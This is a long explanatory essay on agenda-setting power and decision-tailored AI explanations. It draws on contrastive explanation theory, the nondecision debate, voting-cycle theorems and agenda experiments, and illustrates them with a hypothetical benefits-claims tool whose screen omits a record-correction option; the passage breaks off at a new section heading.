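# Agenda-setting power over the decisions that AI explanations serve

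## What does it mean to build an explanation for a decision?

Agenda-setting power is the ability to determine which questions come up for decision and which options people consider. Political theorists developed the idea by studying councils, committees and legislatures. It bears on artificial intelligence because public bodies use AI systems to sort cases and recommend actions, often with an explanation. An official who reads "suspend this claim, because..." learns why the system recommends suspension over the other options on the screen. If someone else chose those options, that person influenced the decision, even if the explanation is true. Few researchers have studied the two subjects together, so most links between them are inferences from one field to the other.

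A decision-tailored explanation gives only the information that bears on choosing from a given option set. The option set consists of the courses of action that a decision-maker sees or treats as available.

### What a choice hinges on

The reason to tailor an explanation to a decision is mainly to save time. A caseworker with a long queue cannot read a full account of how a model produced its score, and most of that account would make no difference to what she does next. There is also a philosophical reason to think that a partial account can be enough. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a paper on explaining automated plans, cites Hilton, a theorist of everyday explanation, for the point that someone who asks "why this rather than that?" needs only the difference between the two cases, not a full causal analysis. *Explainable AI* (2017), an essay that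 urges AI researchers to learn from social science, credits the philosopher Peter Lipton with the stronger claim that an answer can be complete even if the person giving it does not know all the causes.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of this literature for AI researchers, gives the example of a program that labels a picture as a beetle. If someone asks why the picture was labeled a beetle instead of a spider, a good, short answer is that the creature has six legs. That answer doesn't explain why it was labeled a beetle instead of a bee, since bees also have six legs.

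Decisions work in the same way. A choice hinges on a fact when learning the fact would change which option is best. More formally, for an option set A, a fact F is decisive if the best member of A given F differs from the best member of A given not-F. Whether a fact about a benefit claim is decisive therefore depends on which things somebody might do with the claim.

### Topic, contrast class and relevance relation

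The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, built a general theory around this dependence. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the same words can express different why-questions in different settings. To know which question someone is asking, a listener needs three things. The first is the topic, the fact that the questioner takes for granted and wants a reason for. In "Why is this conductor warped?" the topic is that the conductor is warped. The second is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The questioner may want to know why this conductor warped and another did not, or why it warped when it could have kept its shape. The third is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason counts. An engineer might want the events that led up to the warping, the standing conditions that let those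 events have that effect (such as a magnetic field of a certain strength), or the function that a warped conductor serves in the power station.

Van Fraassen writes a why-question as a triple, ⟨P, X, R⟩, for topic, contrast class and relevance relation. A direct answer then has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives that answer claims that P is true, that everything else in X is false, that A is true, and that A bears the relation R to P and X. None of these claims is about anything outside X. He also grades answers only by comparison within X. A good A favours P over the other members of X, and it can do so while lowering the probability of P, because the advantage is only relative.

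Van Fraassen also allows for questions that deserve no direct answer. If someone asks "Did you wear the black hat yesterday or did you wear the white one?", a person who wore no hat should say "Neither", a corrective answer that denies something the question presupposes. To give it, she has to know what she wore. For van Fraassen, whether a why-question properly arises depends on what the people in the conversation already accept, so one audience may rightly reject a question that another has no grounds to reject.

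Van Fraassen wrote about facts, while a recommendation concerns something nobody has done yet. Extending his theory to recommendations is a modest step, and AI researchers have already taken it. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* reads him as holding that a why-question can mean "why is A better than some alternatives?". *Explanation from Specification* (2020) adapts his theory to machine learning and asks why P is the output rather than the other possibilities in X.

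The source of the contrast, X, is less settled. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which models such explanations formally, gives the output that the questioner expected as one source. But *Explainable AI* warns that it may not be easy to get the contrast from the person asking. The obvious fallback for a designer who cannot get it from the user is the list of outputs that the tool can produce. It is reasonable to infer that the tool's option set then becomes the contrast class, and that the user may never learn there was a contrast to choose.

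### Why rob banks?

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel illustrated the contrastive view of explanation with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. *50 words for snow 7* (2017), a post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, says that Garfinkel arrived at this view independently of van Fraassen and that the story is apocryphal. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "Well, that's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton robs instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robs banks instead of gas stations or grocery stores. His answer is true and explains that choice well, but it takes for granted that he will rob somebody, which is what the priest wanted to discuss.

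The priest asked his question aloud and knows what he meant, so he can tell at once that he got the answer to a different one. An official who reads a tool's explanation may not have asked a question, and the one the explanation answers was chosen beforehand.

Garfinkel drew a political conclusion from this. Nobody can cover every possible contrast, so nobody can give a full explanation, and stopping at one set of contrasts is a value choice. One of his cases is an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that, in his telling, recommended lobotomies for rioters. Its argument was that some people riot and others do not, so the individuals must differ, and doctors can therefore identify potential rioters in advance and treat them. Comparing one person with another makes facts about brains relevant but excludes conditions they share, such as bad housing, which is where someone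 asking why there was a riot at all would start looking.

Calling the choice of contrast a "value choice" may overstate it slightly. Some contrasts suit a given purpose better than others, and Garfinkel held that some objects of explanation give rise to stable causal relations while others do not. But someone has to supply the purpose, because the facts of a case do not.

### The objection about relevance

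Critics have objected more to the relevance relation, R, than to the contrast class. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued in 1987 that van Fraassen had put no limit on what R could be, so that on his theory "almost anything can explain almost anything". In their example, as retold by Lloyd and Anderson (1993) in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class is his dying on other days of that year, and R is astral influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets would then count as an explanation.

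Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen did set a limit. Accepted science first determines which factors are relevant, and the questioner then selects among those according to their interests. Astrology fails at the first stage, so he would reject the question. This defence seems to answer the example, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that the theory then relies mostly on currently accepted science to tell explanations from non-explanations, and offers little guidance where scientists disagree about whether a model explains something.

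This dispute matters less for agenda-setting than it might, because an argument about power can rest on the contrast class, the less disputed half of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that traditional theories can also accept that people's interests determine which contrast they want explained. The dispute is over whether interests also determine what explains it. *Explanation and determination* (2011), a Leiden doctoral thesis, describes it as commonly accepted that most or all explanations involve contrasts. However, *Explanation from Specification* cites a review by Worrall, who denied that the contrastive approach applies to scientific explanation.

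Relevance raises a separate problem in a public office, where law plays roughly the role that science plays in the Kennedy case. A recent change of address might be relevant because it raised a model's score, yet legally irrelevant because no rule lets the office stop a benefit on the grounds that the claimant moved. An explanation that cites the address could accurately describe how the model reached its score but be useless as a legal reason for stopping the benefit.

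### A benefits office with a missing option

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office uses a tool that compares claims with payroll records. The tool flags one claim and recommends that the caseworker suspend payments rather than continue them, because the record shows earnings above the limit for three months in a row. The record does show those earnings, but the office also has a procedure for correcting a wrong record, which the tool does not offer as an option.

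Once "correct the record" is added to the options, other facts start to matter: whether the payroll entry belongs to this claimant or to someone with the same name, whether the employer filed the same month twice, who can amend the entry, and how long that takes. The time an amendment takes has no bearing on whether to suspend or continue. The possible mix-up was already relevant, since a wrong record is a reason to continue, but perhaps not enough to change the decision, and an explanation tailored to a decision leaves out facts that don't change it.

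A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose that suspending a sound claim does 10 units of harm, continuing an unsound one does 6, and correcting the record first does 2, whatever the check finds. Suspending an unsound claim or continuing a sound one does no harm. If p is the chance that the record is wrong, the expected harm is 10p from suspending and 6(1 − p) from continuing.

| Chance that the record is wrong | Suspend | Continue | Correct the record |
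|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Now suppose the employer has another worker with the same name and date of birth, which raises the chance of an error from 10% to 30%. If the caseworker has only the two options, she should suspend either way, so an explanation that mentions only what the choice depends on rightly omits the other worker. Once correcting the record is available as a third option, the other worker's existence changes the best choice from suspending to correcting.

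Adding an option can also make evidence irrelevant. Suppose new evidence raises the chance of error from 30% to 50%. If the caseworker can only suspend or continue, that evidence settles the choice. If the caseworker can also correct the record, it makes no difference, because correcting the record is the best option at either level. So when options are added, the explanation may need to drop some facts as well as add others.

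At 30% the tool's statement is still true, because suspending is better than continuing, and an auditor who checked the explanation against the file would find nothing wrong with it. Correcting the record is better than both, but the explanation doesn't cover that option because it lies outside the contrast class. A caseworker who knows the correction procedure can reject both options and use it, but a new colleague who has never heard of it has no reason to think that anything is missing.

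A careful designer might mention the namesake anyway. That would be sensible, but it breaks the rule of giving only information relevant to the listed options, and the best reason to break that rule is that the list may be wrong.

### Who controls what

Somebody can control the option set on that caseworker's screen. They can also control the framing, which means presenting a question or an option so that some considerations stand out and others recede. "Pause payments pending review" and "stop this family's income" could be labels for the same button. They can also control the content of the explanation, which is the facts and reasons it gives for preferring one option to another. Each of these can change while the others stay the same. For instance, a designer could keep both options and both labels but cite the size of the possible overpayment instead of the three months of earnings.

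Content, framing and the option set are not equally easy to check. An auditor can compare content with the file. Framing is harder to check because two slanted labels may both be accurate, and it takes an experiment to learn whether the wording influences anyone. A missing option leaves nothing in the explanation to check. The option set also determines which facts qualify for a decision-tailored explanation, so whoever sets it shapes part of the content even if someone else writes the explanation. Political scientists use the term "second face of power" for keeping an issue from coming up for decision. The unlisted correction looks like a small instance of this, though that comparison is an inference and the omission need not have been deliberate.

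Four parties could have left the correction off the list of options. The developer, who builds the model or the tool around it, may have trained it on past claims labelled only "suspended" or "continued". The operator, who configures and runs the tool and writes its prompts, may have known about corrections but left them out because another team handles them. The official, the elected or appointed person who takes or signs the decision, may have asked only "should I suspend or continue?" Or the AI system may have suggested only two options when asked an open question about what to do with the claim. The caseworker sees the same screen in all four cases, but each needs a different repair: new training labels, a new configuration, a better question, or a check on what the system proposes. Control can also be split, with the developer fixing the options, the operator's prompt setting the tone,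 and the model selecting the facts.

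## What is the second face of power, and can it be observed?

The idea of correcting the record never came up in the benefits office, so a researcher who studied only the choices that caseworkers made would find no sign of a dispute. Political scientists ran into this problem around 1960, when they were trying to establish who governed American cities.

### Who won in New Haven

Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) studied power in New Haven, Connecticut. As Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl examined decisions in three areas (urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations) and judged people influential if they got their proposals adopted. Different people were influential in each area, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city, a position political scientists call pluralism. The city's social and economic elites were also mostly different people.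 Wolfinger's *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) reports that, by Dahl's criteria, New Haven had 231 "Social Notables" and 238 "Economic Notables", and only 24 people were both.

The pluralists' method detects power only over proposals that somebody made. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected that the pluralists saw only the first face of power, winning open decisions, and missed the second, keeping matters off the agenda.

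Baldwin thinks later writers were unfair to call Dahl's view "one-dimensional". Bachrach and Baratz criticised only one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*, and the book discusses issues that never surfaced. Dahl also worked out that influence could take about 14,000 forms. On Baldwin's reading, the argument was much more about how to detect power than about what the word means. Detecting power is also the hard part when an option is missing from a screen.

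### Grievances that people keep to themselves

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, defined the second face more exactly. A nondecision-making situation exists when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations and the instruments of force, singly or together, prevent certain grievances from becoming issues that call for a decision. This is different from deciding not to act. A council that debates a new clinic and votes it down has made a decision, but if the people who need the clinic never ask for it because they know how the council treats such requests, the council has no proposal to decide on.

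Their example comes from *Small Town in Mass Society*, Vidich and Bensman's 1958 study of a town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that most of its leaders were not professionals, and that by tradition it settled every issue by unanimous vote. So they decided to keep quiet, and nobody else ever decided anything about their grievances. The town's leaders may have kept up the barrier without being aware of it.

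However, Wolfinger points out that the same study of Springdale describes a Community Club that prodded the village board into action. When people gathered enough support for a measure, the board gave way because it feared they would otherwise run rival candidates. Like the school administrators, the board was anticipating a reaction, but this time the anticipation favoured change.

### Defining the alternatives

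Bachrach and Baratz called such barriers the "mobilization of bias", a phrase they took from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. It means that rules, values and procedures favour some issues and shut out others. Schattschneider also wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". In the passage, as reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he contrasts politics with a college debate, where the debaters agree on the issue in advance. Political opponents rarely agree on what the issue is, because whoever defines it gains power.

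Schattschneider's chapter *The Displacement of Conflicts* (1960) depicts the political universe as a circle crossed by two lines in different directions. Each line divides people into sides differently, and the outcome depends on which division dominates. The question "Suspend or continue?" divides people who worry about overpayments from people who worry about hardship. The question "Is this record right?" could put both groups on the same side, since neither gains from a payroll entry that belongs to someone else.

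Steven Lukes added a third dimension of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) and restates it in *Nobody to Shoot?*, a dialogue with the political scientist Clarissa Hayward. Besides winning open disputes and controlling agendas, people can have power by influencing what others want and believe in ways that work against their interests. Observers can rarely see this directly. They have to infer that people would have thought and acted differently without it, which requires some account of those people's "real" interests. Critics called that idea unempirical, paternalist or covertly Marxist.

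All three could occur in the benefits office. A supervisor might overrule a caseworker who wants to correct a record. The screen might omit the option to correct records, so that a claimant's complaint has no effect. Or the staff might use the two-button screen for so long that they come to see checking records as a waste of time. Researchers have begun to apply Lukes's scheme to AI. Bahrami (2025), for example, uses it in an argument about AI and dominant narratives, but applying it to a list of options is an inference.

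### Why does the official comply?

In 1963, Bachrach and Baratz defined "power" more narrowly than it is used in phrases such as "the second face of power". Under their definition, A has power over B when they disagree over values or a course of action, and B does what A wants for fear that A will take away something B cares about more.

They illustrate this with an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man halts because he fears being shot, the sentry has exercised power. But he may be a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, in which case the gun made no difference and the sentry had authority. If a saboteur runs for the gate and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force, because the saboteur did not comply. An onlooker who saw only the first man stop could not tell whether the sentry had exercised power or authority.

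Bachrach and Baratz distinguish five relationships, which they apply to white residents of an imaginary Southern town where a federal court has ordered desegregation.

| Relationship | Why B acts as A wants | Example in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Power | B fears a severe penalty | Officials who fear a contempt charge |
| Authority | B thinks that good reasons could support the demand | Moderates who accept the ruling, or at least the court's procedure |
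| Influence | B neither fears a penalty nor finds the demand reasonable | People who reject the ruling but follow neighbours they respect |
| Manipulation | B does not notice that anyone is demanding anything | People who conform with little idea of what is at issue |
| Force | B does not comply, and A imposes the penalty | An official in jail for contempt |

Suppose a caseworker suspends a claim because a true explanation persuades her that suspending is better than continuing. She does not know that someone removed "correct the record" from the list. Authority best fits her choice between suspending and continuing, because she accepts the recommendation for stated reasons that she shares. Influence does not fit, because she has reasons for what she does. Power in the narrow sense does not fit either, because nobody has threatened her over the missing option, and Bachrach and Baratz require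 that a person under power understand what she is choosing between.

But those reasons don't cover the shortening of the list. If the operator removed the option and hid this from the caseworker, that is manipulation, in which the person making a demand disguises its nature and source. Bachrach and Baratz class manipulation as a kind of force because its target has no choice about what to do. The caseworker can choose between suspending and continuing, but she can't choose whether those are the only two options. Bachrach and Baratz's text says manipulation involves a conflict of values, but their table says it does not. The table fits her case better because she may have no conflict of values with the operator.

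If nobody concealed anything, and the option is missing because an old form had only two boxes, none of the five words quite describes how the list became short. "Mobilization of bias" is a closer description.

Bachrach and Baratz allow that the caseworker can defer to authority while someone manipulates her, because they separate the means by which A seeks compliance from B's reason for giving it. They also describe "false" authority, in which B believes that A could give good reasons but A could not. In their example, a policeman asks to enter your house, and you let him in because you assume that he has a justification. If you learn that he has none and still do as he says, you are now responding to power.

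The caseworker could find out which she is dealing with by asking why the list has only two options. An answer such as "Another team makes corrections, so send them the file" might satisfy her. If the operator has no reason she could accept, the authority behind the list was false. If she then keeps to the list because her manager would discipline her for leaving it, the relationship has become one of power. In the narrow sense, then, the best-hidden agenda control is not power, because nobody fears a penalty. That seems a good reason to keep the broader sense when discussing option sets.

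### Studying something that did not happen

Wolfinger argued that the idea of nondecisions was close to useless for research because it relied on unrealistic assumptions about political life and required data that are hard or impossible to get. He argued that even the data researchers could collect would not support sensible conclusions about who holds power. He added that nobody, including Bachrach and Baratz, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions.

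Bachrach and Baratz anticipated part of this in 1963. They granted that a nondecision is invisible, but said that a researcher can discern a latent issue and the mobilization of bias, and can therefore study how the bias affects the issue. In Springdale, this means finding out what the school administrators wanted and which customs discouraged them from asking for it.

Finding out what people want is not always easy. Wolfinger notes that Bachrach and Baratz themselves, in their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, expected little from direct questions, because people on either side of a nondecision might be unaware of it, wish to hide it, or be preoccupied with having lost.

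Silence can be ambiguous, as it was in New Haven, where a citizens' commission did not object to Mayor Lee's proposals for urban renewal. Dahl counted this as part of his evidence that business did not dominate the programme. His critics suspected that the commission, or the interests behind it, might be so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would oppose. Wolfinger replied that Dahl had much other evidence, and that by the early 1960s the commission had a reputation for being under the mayor's control. He also pointed to the programme's size. By 1966 New Haven's renewal score was $790.25 per head, against an average of $53.51 for all cities. Spending on that scale suggests that Lee was not timid, but the figures don't show which plans he left out, and business might have wanted a very large programme.

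Wolfinger's objection to the 1970 definition is harder to answer. *Power and Poverty* redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger replied that, by this definition, a decision-maker makes a nondecision every time he wins. The book even counts a Baltimore business association's support for racial integration as a nondecision, because it helped sustain a split between middle-class and militant Black residents. A concept that covers both silencing people and supporting part of their cause is too broad to be very useful, and the 1963 version is better.

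Data may be less scarce for software than for towns. An agency might hold old versions of a screen, design documents, a procedure manual and a file of complaints. If "correct the record" appears in the manual but not on the screen, a researcher can see the omission without guessing at anybody's hidden wishes. But this is an inference about what agencies keep, and some will keep very little.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, made a different objection, that Bachrach and Baratz had conflated covert control, in which someone suppresses an issue, with a general bias in a community's values and procedures, which need not discriminate between targets and can even work against the people in charge. The 1963 paper is open to this objection. At one point it describes nondecision-making as a practice of manipulating values and institutions, which requires a manipulator, but later it says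 that the mere existence of biased rules can be enough.

In their reply, *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), Bachrach and Baratz accused Debnam of contradicting himself by saying both that ordinary studies of decisions could observe such acts and that the acts were nonevents, which nobody can observe. Their point about observation is fair, but a person who hides an option still differs from a procedure that happens to exclude it. They also conceded that their idea of interests had perhaps been too subjective, which made it hard to analyse a community where nobody dissents even in private.

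### Dirty air

One way to interpret a city's silence on an issue is to compare that city with others. If dirty air becomes a political issue in one city but not in another where the air is just as bad, the air alone cannot explain the difference. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) took this comparative approach to examine what influenced the pollution issue in fifty-one cities.

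Bachrach and Baratz called the study first-rate. Debnam admired its ingenuity but complained that it reduced the cities to statistics, so readers learned little about how any one community worked. This would be a serious fault in a study of who runs a particular town, but it matters less if the question is whether people can keep an issue off the agenda at all, since a pattern across many cities could answer that.

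Crenson also wrote about Gary, Indiana, and Baldwin disputes Lukes's reading of that case. Lukes asked why steelworkers would submit to breathing poisonous air, but he repeatedly assumed that cleaner air would not lead to job losses. Baldwin considers that assumption central. A steelworker who says nothing about the smoke may have weighed his health against his wages, in which case his silence would be an unhappy choice rather than a sign that someone had shaped his wishes. Lukes accepted in 2005 that everyone has multiple interests and that these can conflict.

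Even so, somebody may have influenced which options workers saw. If the mill could have cut its smoke without cutting jobs, "dirty air or unemployment" left out the best option, and a worker could choose sensibly between those two without ever seeing it. So a researcher needs to find out what else was feasible before interpreting silence as consent or domination.

Crenson's approach would suit AI tools. Suppose two benefits offices have similar claimants and similar error rates in their payroll data, but their screens list different options. If one office corrects hundreds of records a year and the other corrects almost none, the error rates cannot explain the difference, and the screens are an obvious possible cause.

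### Does anyone have to intend it?

In 1962, Bachrach and Baratz held that people can exercise power without intending to. They attributed power to any person or group that "consciously or unconsciously" creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts, in a passage quoted in a blog post, *bacharach and baratz two faces of power* (2007). Debnam put more weight on intention. He wrote that a community's failure to act concerns power if someone can show that the inaction was intentional.

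Lukes takes a position between explaining power by intention and explaining it by structure alone. People can have power whose effects they do not intend, and they can exercise it by failing to act. But power must belong to an identifiable person or group who could have acted otherwise and whom others can hold responsible, so someone whose circumstances leave no alternative is powerless.

Hayward thinks this leaves out too much, and her main example is housing. From the 1930s the US Federal Housing Administration guaranteed home loans on terms that favoured racially segregated neighbourhoods. Up to the early 1960s it insured mortgages on almost a third of new American housing, and less than two percent of those mortgages went to African Americans. Identifiable officials made that policy. By the time of the dialogue, in 2008, no federal agency discriminated in this way, but the earlier lending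 had left white homeowners with property to protect in suburbs that controlled their own zoning and taxes. Even if each family pursued only ordinary aims, Black residents would still have fewer places to live. Hayward says this constraint is a form of power because people created it and could change it, even if nobody now alive is to blame.

Lukes worries that talk of structure gives powerful people an excuse. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, senior Pentagon officials said the Constitution made state and local authorities the first responders. A sheriff in Michigan, whose governor had asked him to wait for a formal request, sent food, water and a rescue team anyway. Lukes takes the contrast as a sign that the officials were less constrained than they claimed, although he accepts that people will disagree about where the limits lie.

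Both arguments apply to the benefits tool, by inference. Perhaps a manager chose the labels "suspended" and "continued" twenty years ago to keep a form short, and a developer later trained the model on those forms. The operator can then say that the software permits only two outputs. Lukes's approach is to ask whether another office with the same software has added a third. Hayward would examine the old labels whether or not anyone deserves blame for them. (Whether the AI system could itself be a responsible agent is a separate question.)

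Both still distinguish moral responsibility, which concerns blame, from political responsibility, which can fall on people who did not cause a problem but can help fix it. An operator who inherited the two-button screen may be responsible for changing it without being to blame for it.

### A test for a missing option

Every screen omits countless options, and most of the omissions don't matter. A missing option is a nondecision if somebody can identify the grievance or option, a barrier keeps it from consideration, and the barrier favours someone. This test is an inference from the debate. The grievance and the barrier come from Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 definition, and the beneficiary comes from the idea that bias works to somebody's advantage.

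An identifiable option needs evidence beyond the researcher's own opinion of what the office should do. In the benefits office, the written correction procedure would be enough, and so would a complaint from a claimant who shares a name with another worker. Wolfinger quotes a similar suggestion by Michael Parenti, who counted a widely felt deprivation as a "non-issue" if it never became an issue because the people who suffered it could not force a confrontation. Accepting an option as well as a grievance helps with Lukes's hardest case, in which people have stopped complaining, because a procedure stays in the manual even after everyone has forgotten to ask for it.

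A barrier produces a nondecision only if it makes a difference. If caseworkers routinely correct records through a separate form, the missing button is just an inconvenience. If their performance targets count only suspensions and continuations, the targets may be a bigger barrier than the screen, and adding a button would change little. An open rejection doesn't count as a nondecision either. If the office publishes a proposal to add the option, hears objections and turns it down, the matter has come up for decision, even if claimants lost unfairly.

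The requirement that somebody benefits is the weakest part of the test, because almost any arrangement suits somebody. Baldwin reports that Dahl also argued for defining power and interests separately, so that researchers could find out who gains instead of settling it by definition. The requirement is still useful if the researcher has to name the beneficiary and the benefit. For example, the team that handles corrections might have a shorter queue, or the agency might save money while it withholds payments. If the researcher finds nobody who gains, the case is better described as an oversight than a nondecision.

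A group can benefit from a barrier it didn't build. The corrections team, for example, might never have seen the caseworkers' screen. An email that says "leave out corrections, they slow us down" would be evidence of covert control, while a label that the developer copied from an old form would point to inherited bias. The omission could pass the test in either case, so the researcher should record separately whether anyone intended it.

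## How far can the author of the options steer a choice?

A researcher who finds a missing option still doesn't know how much its absence matters. Economists and political scientists have calculated this for some simple cases by specifying what each person wants and letting someone control the options or the order of the votes. In these models, nobody has to lie to influence the result. The models describe human voters and chairs, so applying them to AI tools is an inference.

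### Three officials and three policies

Suppose three officials must choose one policy for claims with a doubtful payroll record. They can suspend payments (A), continue them (B), or correct the record first (C). The first official wants quick decisions and low spending, so she ranks the policies A > B > C. The second worries about hardship and ranks them B > C > A. The third wants to pay the right amount but would rather underpay than overpay, and so ranks them C > A > B.

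If three officials vote on two policies at a time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Every official has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a loop, which political scientists call a voting cycle. The chair can pick the result by picking which pair they vote on first.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Policy adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
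| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

Whichever policy the chair holds back until the second vote wins. If she wants correction to win, she starts with a vote between continuing and suspension. The office can then accurately explain that the officials chose correction over suspension because two of the three prefer it. The contrast class contains only those two policies, so the explanation leaves out that two of the three also prefer continuing over correction. A chair who can delete policies doesn't need to control the order, because each policy wins once she removes the one that beats it.

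The officials could look ahead. If the first vote is A against B, they can see that A would then lose to C, while B would beat C. So the first vote decides whether they end up with B or C. The first official prefers B to C, so she votes for B even though A is her favourite, and B wins. A chair who wants C and expects everyone to vote sincerely, for the policy they prefer in each pair, would therefore fail. But a chair who expects them to look ahead can start with B against C instead, and the same reasoning then leads them to C.

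Looking ahead may protect voters better in other settings. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) describes a large literature in which an agenda setter has near-dictatorial influence over sincere voters but much less over strategic voters, who look ahead. The article argues that this literature covers only one type of agenda, and that setters regain some influence over strategic voters under other types common in parliaments.

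*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes one proposal after another and adapts each to the result of the last vote. Although the voters look ahead and the setter can't commit to future proposals, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever policy was in force at the start. This result depends on a condition on preferences called manipulability, which holds in many settings with a wide range of possible policies, including dividing resources.

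### How far a sequence of votes can lead

The three rankings above are contrived, and most groups choosing among three policies would not cycle. Richard McKelvey showed that cycles are much harder to avoid when policies vary in two or more ways at once, such as the size of a budget and the length of a review. In his 1976 paper, *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, he proved that if no policy can survive every challenge, all possible policies belong to a single cycle. In that case, according to the explainer *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, some other policy can always win a majority against the current one. A chair who knows what everyone wants can therefore build a chain of majority votes from any starting policy to any other.

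The theorem assumes majority rule and sincere voting. According to the encyclopedia article *McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem*, the original proof also assumed Euclidean preferences, in which each voter has an ideal policy and prefers whatever is closer to it. If policies vary along a single line, such as a budget from low to high, the median voter's ideal beats every other policy and there is no cycle. With two or more dimensions, an unbeatable policy exists only if the voters' ideals are arranged in an unusual way, such as with radial symmetry.

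*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) drops the Euclidean assumption and requires only that people's preferences be continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Under these conditions, a chair can generally reach virtually any policy, including one that everybody likes less than some alternative.

That last possibility sounds absurd, but it takes only one more policy to produce it in the benefits office. Let D be suspending payments without telling the claimant. All three officials think this is worse than an ordinary suspension, so each ranks D just below A:

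- First official: A > D > B > C
- Second official: B > C > A > D
- Third official: C > A > D > B

The chair starts with A against C, and C wins. She then puts C against B, and B wins. Finally she puts B against D, and D wins with the votes of the first and third officials. The office now suspends people without telling them, although all three officials would rather tell them. Each vote was fair, and a truthful explanation of the last one could be that most officials prefer D to continuing payments.

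A chair who tried this would probably face complaints, since anyone could ask for another vote on A. Long chains of votes are also conspicuous. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, accept McKelvey's theorem but find that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of the voters' ideals than away from it, so they expect plausible agendas to end somewhere in the middle. The theorem is better evidence of what a chair could do with unlimited votes and patient colleagues than of what chairs usually do.

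### Rules that stop the cycle

If majorities can replace any policy with another, legislatures should keep changing their policies. The economist McMurray repeats Gordon Tullock's 1981 observation that nobody sees this instability in practice. *Structure-induced equilibrium and legislative choice* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1981) answered Tullock by pointing to the rules of real legislatures, which restrict the proposals members can make.

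Kenneth Shepsle's *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) considers legislatures that vote on one dimension at a time. It examines committees, the jurisdictions that divide subjects among them, and the rules that limit amendments. Together, these rules and the members' preferences can produce a stable result, which Shepsle calls a structure-induced equilibrium.

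For example, suppose three officials must set a budget and a time limit for reviews. Their ideals are 80 and two weeks, 100 and six weeks, and 120 and four weeks. Each cares as much about a difference of 10 in the budget as about a difference of one week. If the rules require separate votes, the median wins each time and the result is 100 and four weeks. No change to the budget alone or the time limit alone could win a majority.

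However, the second and third officials would both prefer 110 and five weeks, because it is closer to each of their ideals. They can't get it because the rules don't let anyone propose both changes together. The rules produce stability by keeping a popular option off the agenda, so whoever writes the rules has some of the power that the rules take from the chair. A screen on which an official chooses the amount first and then the time limit works similarly.

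### A flying club chooses its aircraft

Plott and Levine (1978) tested this sort of influence on fellow members of a large flying club. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* describes the single meeting at which the club would choose the size and composition of its fleet by majority vote. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about the rest. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

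In the procedure they studied, people vote between sets of options, narrowing the field until one option remains. How the options are grouped can change the result even when there is a clear favourite. For example, nine members might be choosing between six, seven and eight planes. Four want six, two want seven but would take eight over six, and three want eight. Seven planes would beat six by five votes to four, and beat eight by six votes to three. But if the chair first asks, "Do we want seven planes, yes or no?" and everyone votes for the set that contains their favourite, seven loses by seven votes to two. Eight then beats six by five votes to four.

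This result depends on how people choose between sets. A member who wants six and dreads eight might vote for seven in the first round to eliminate eight. If all four who want six did so, seven would win. A chair rarely knows which rule each person will follow, so Plott and Levine modeled each person's decision rule as a random variable.

One meeting can't establish much, because the club might have chosen the same fleet under any agenda. Plott and Levine therefore ran laboratory experiments, where they could set both the agenda and what participants had to gain, and concluded that the club's decision was not an accident. Their earlier working paper, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975), reports several series of experiments and claims that the agenda's influence is systematic enough to model mathematically. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* limits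 the claim to "a range of circumstances" whose boundaries nobody yet knew.

The first experiments severely restricted conversation, which might have kept participants from spotting what the chair was doing. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, therefore designed an experiment that encouraged discussion, and the agenda was still a predominant factor in the final choice. In a later series of experiments, Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, found that a designer could move group decisions towards his own preferences by choosing subcommittees, chairpersons and voting rules. The participants thought the procedure was fair, so a lack of complaints about a list of options is weak evidence that nobody is using it to steer the choice.

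### A budget of 140 or 60

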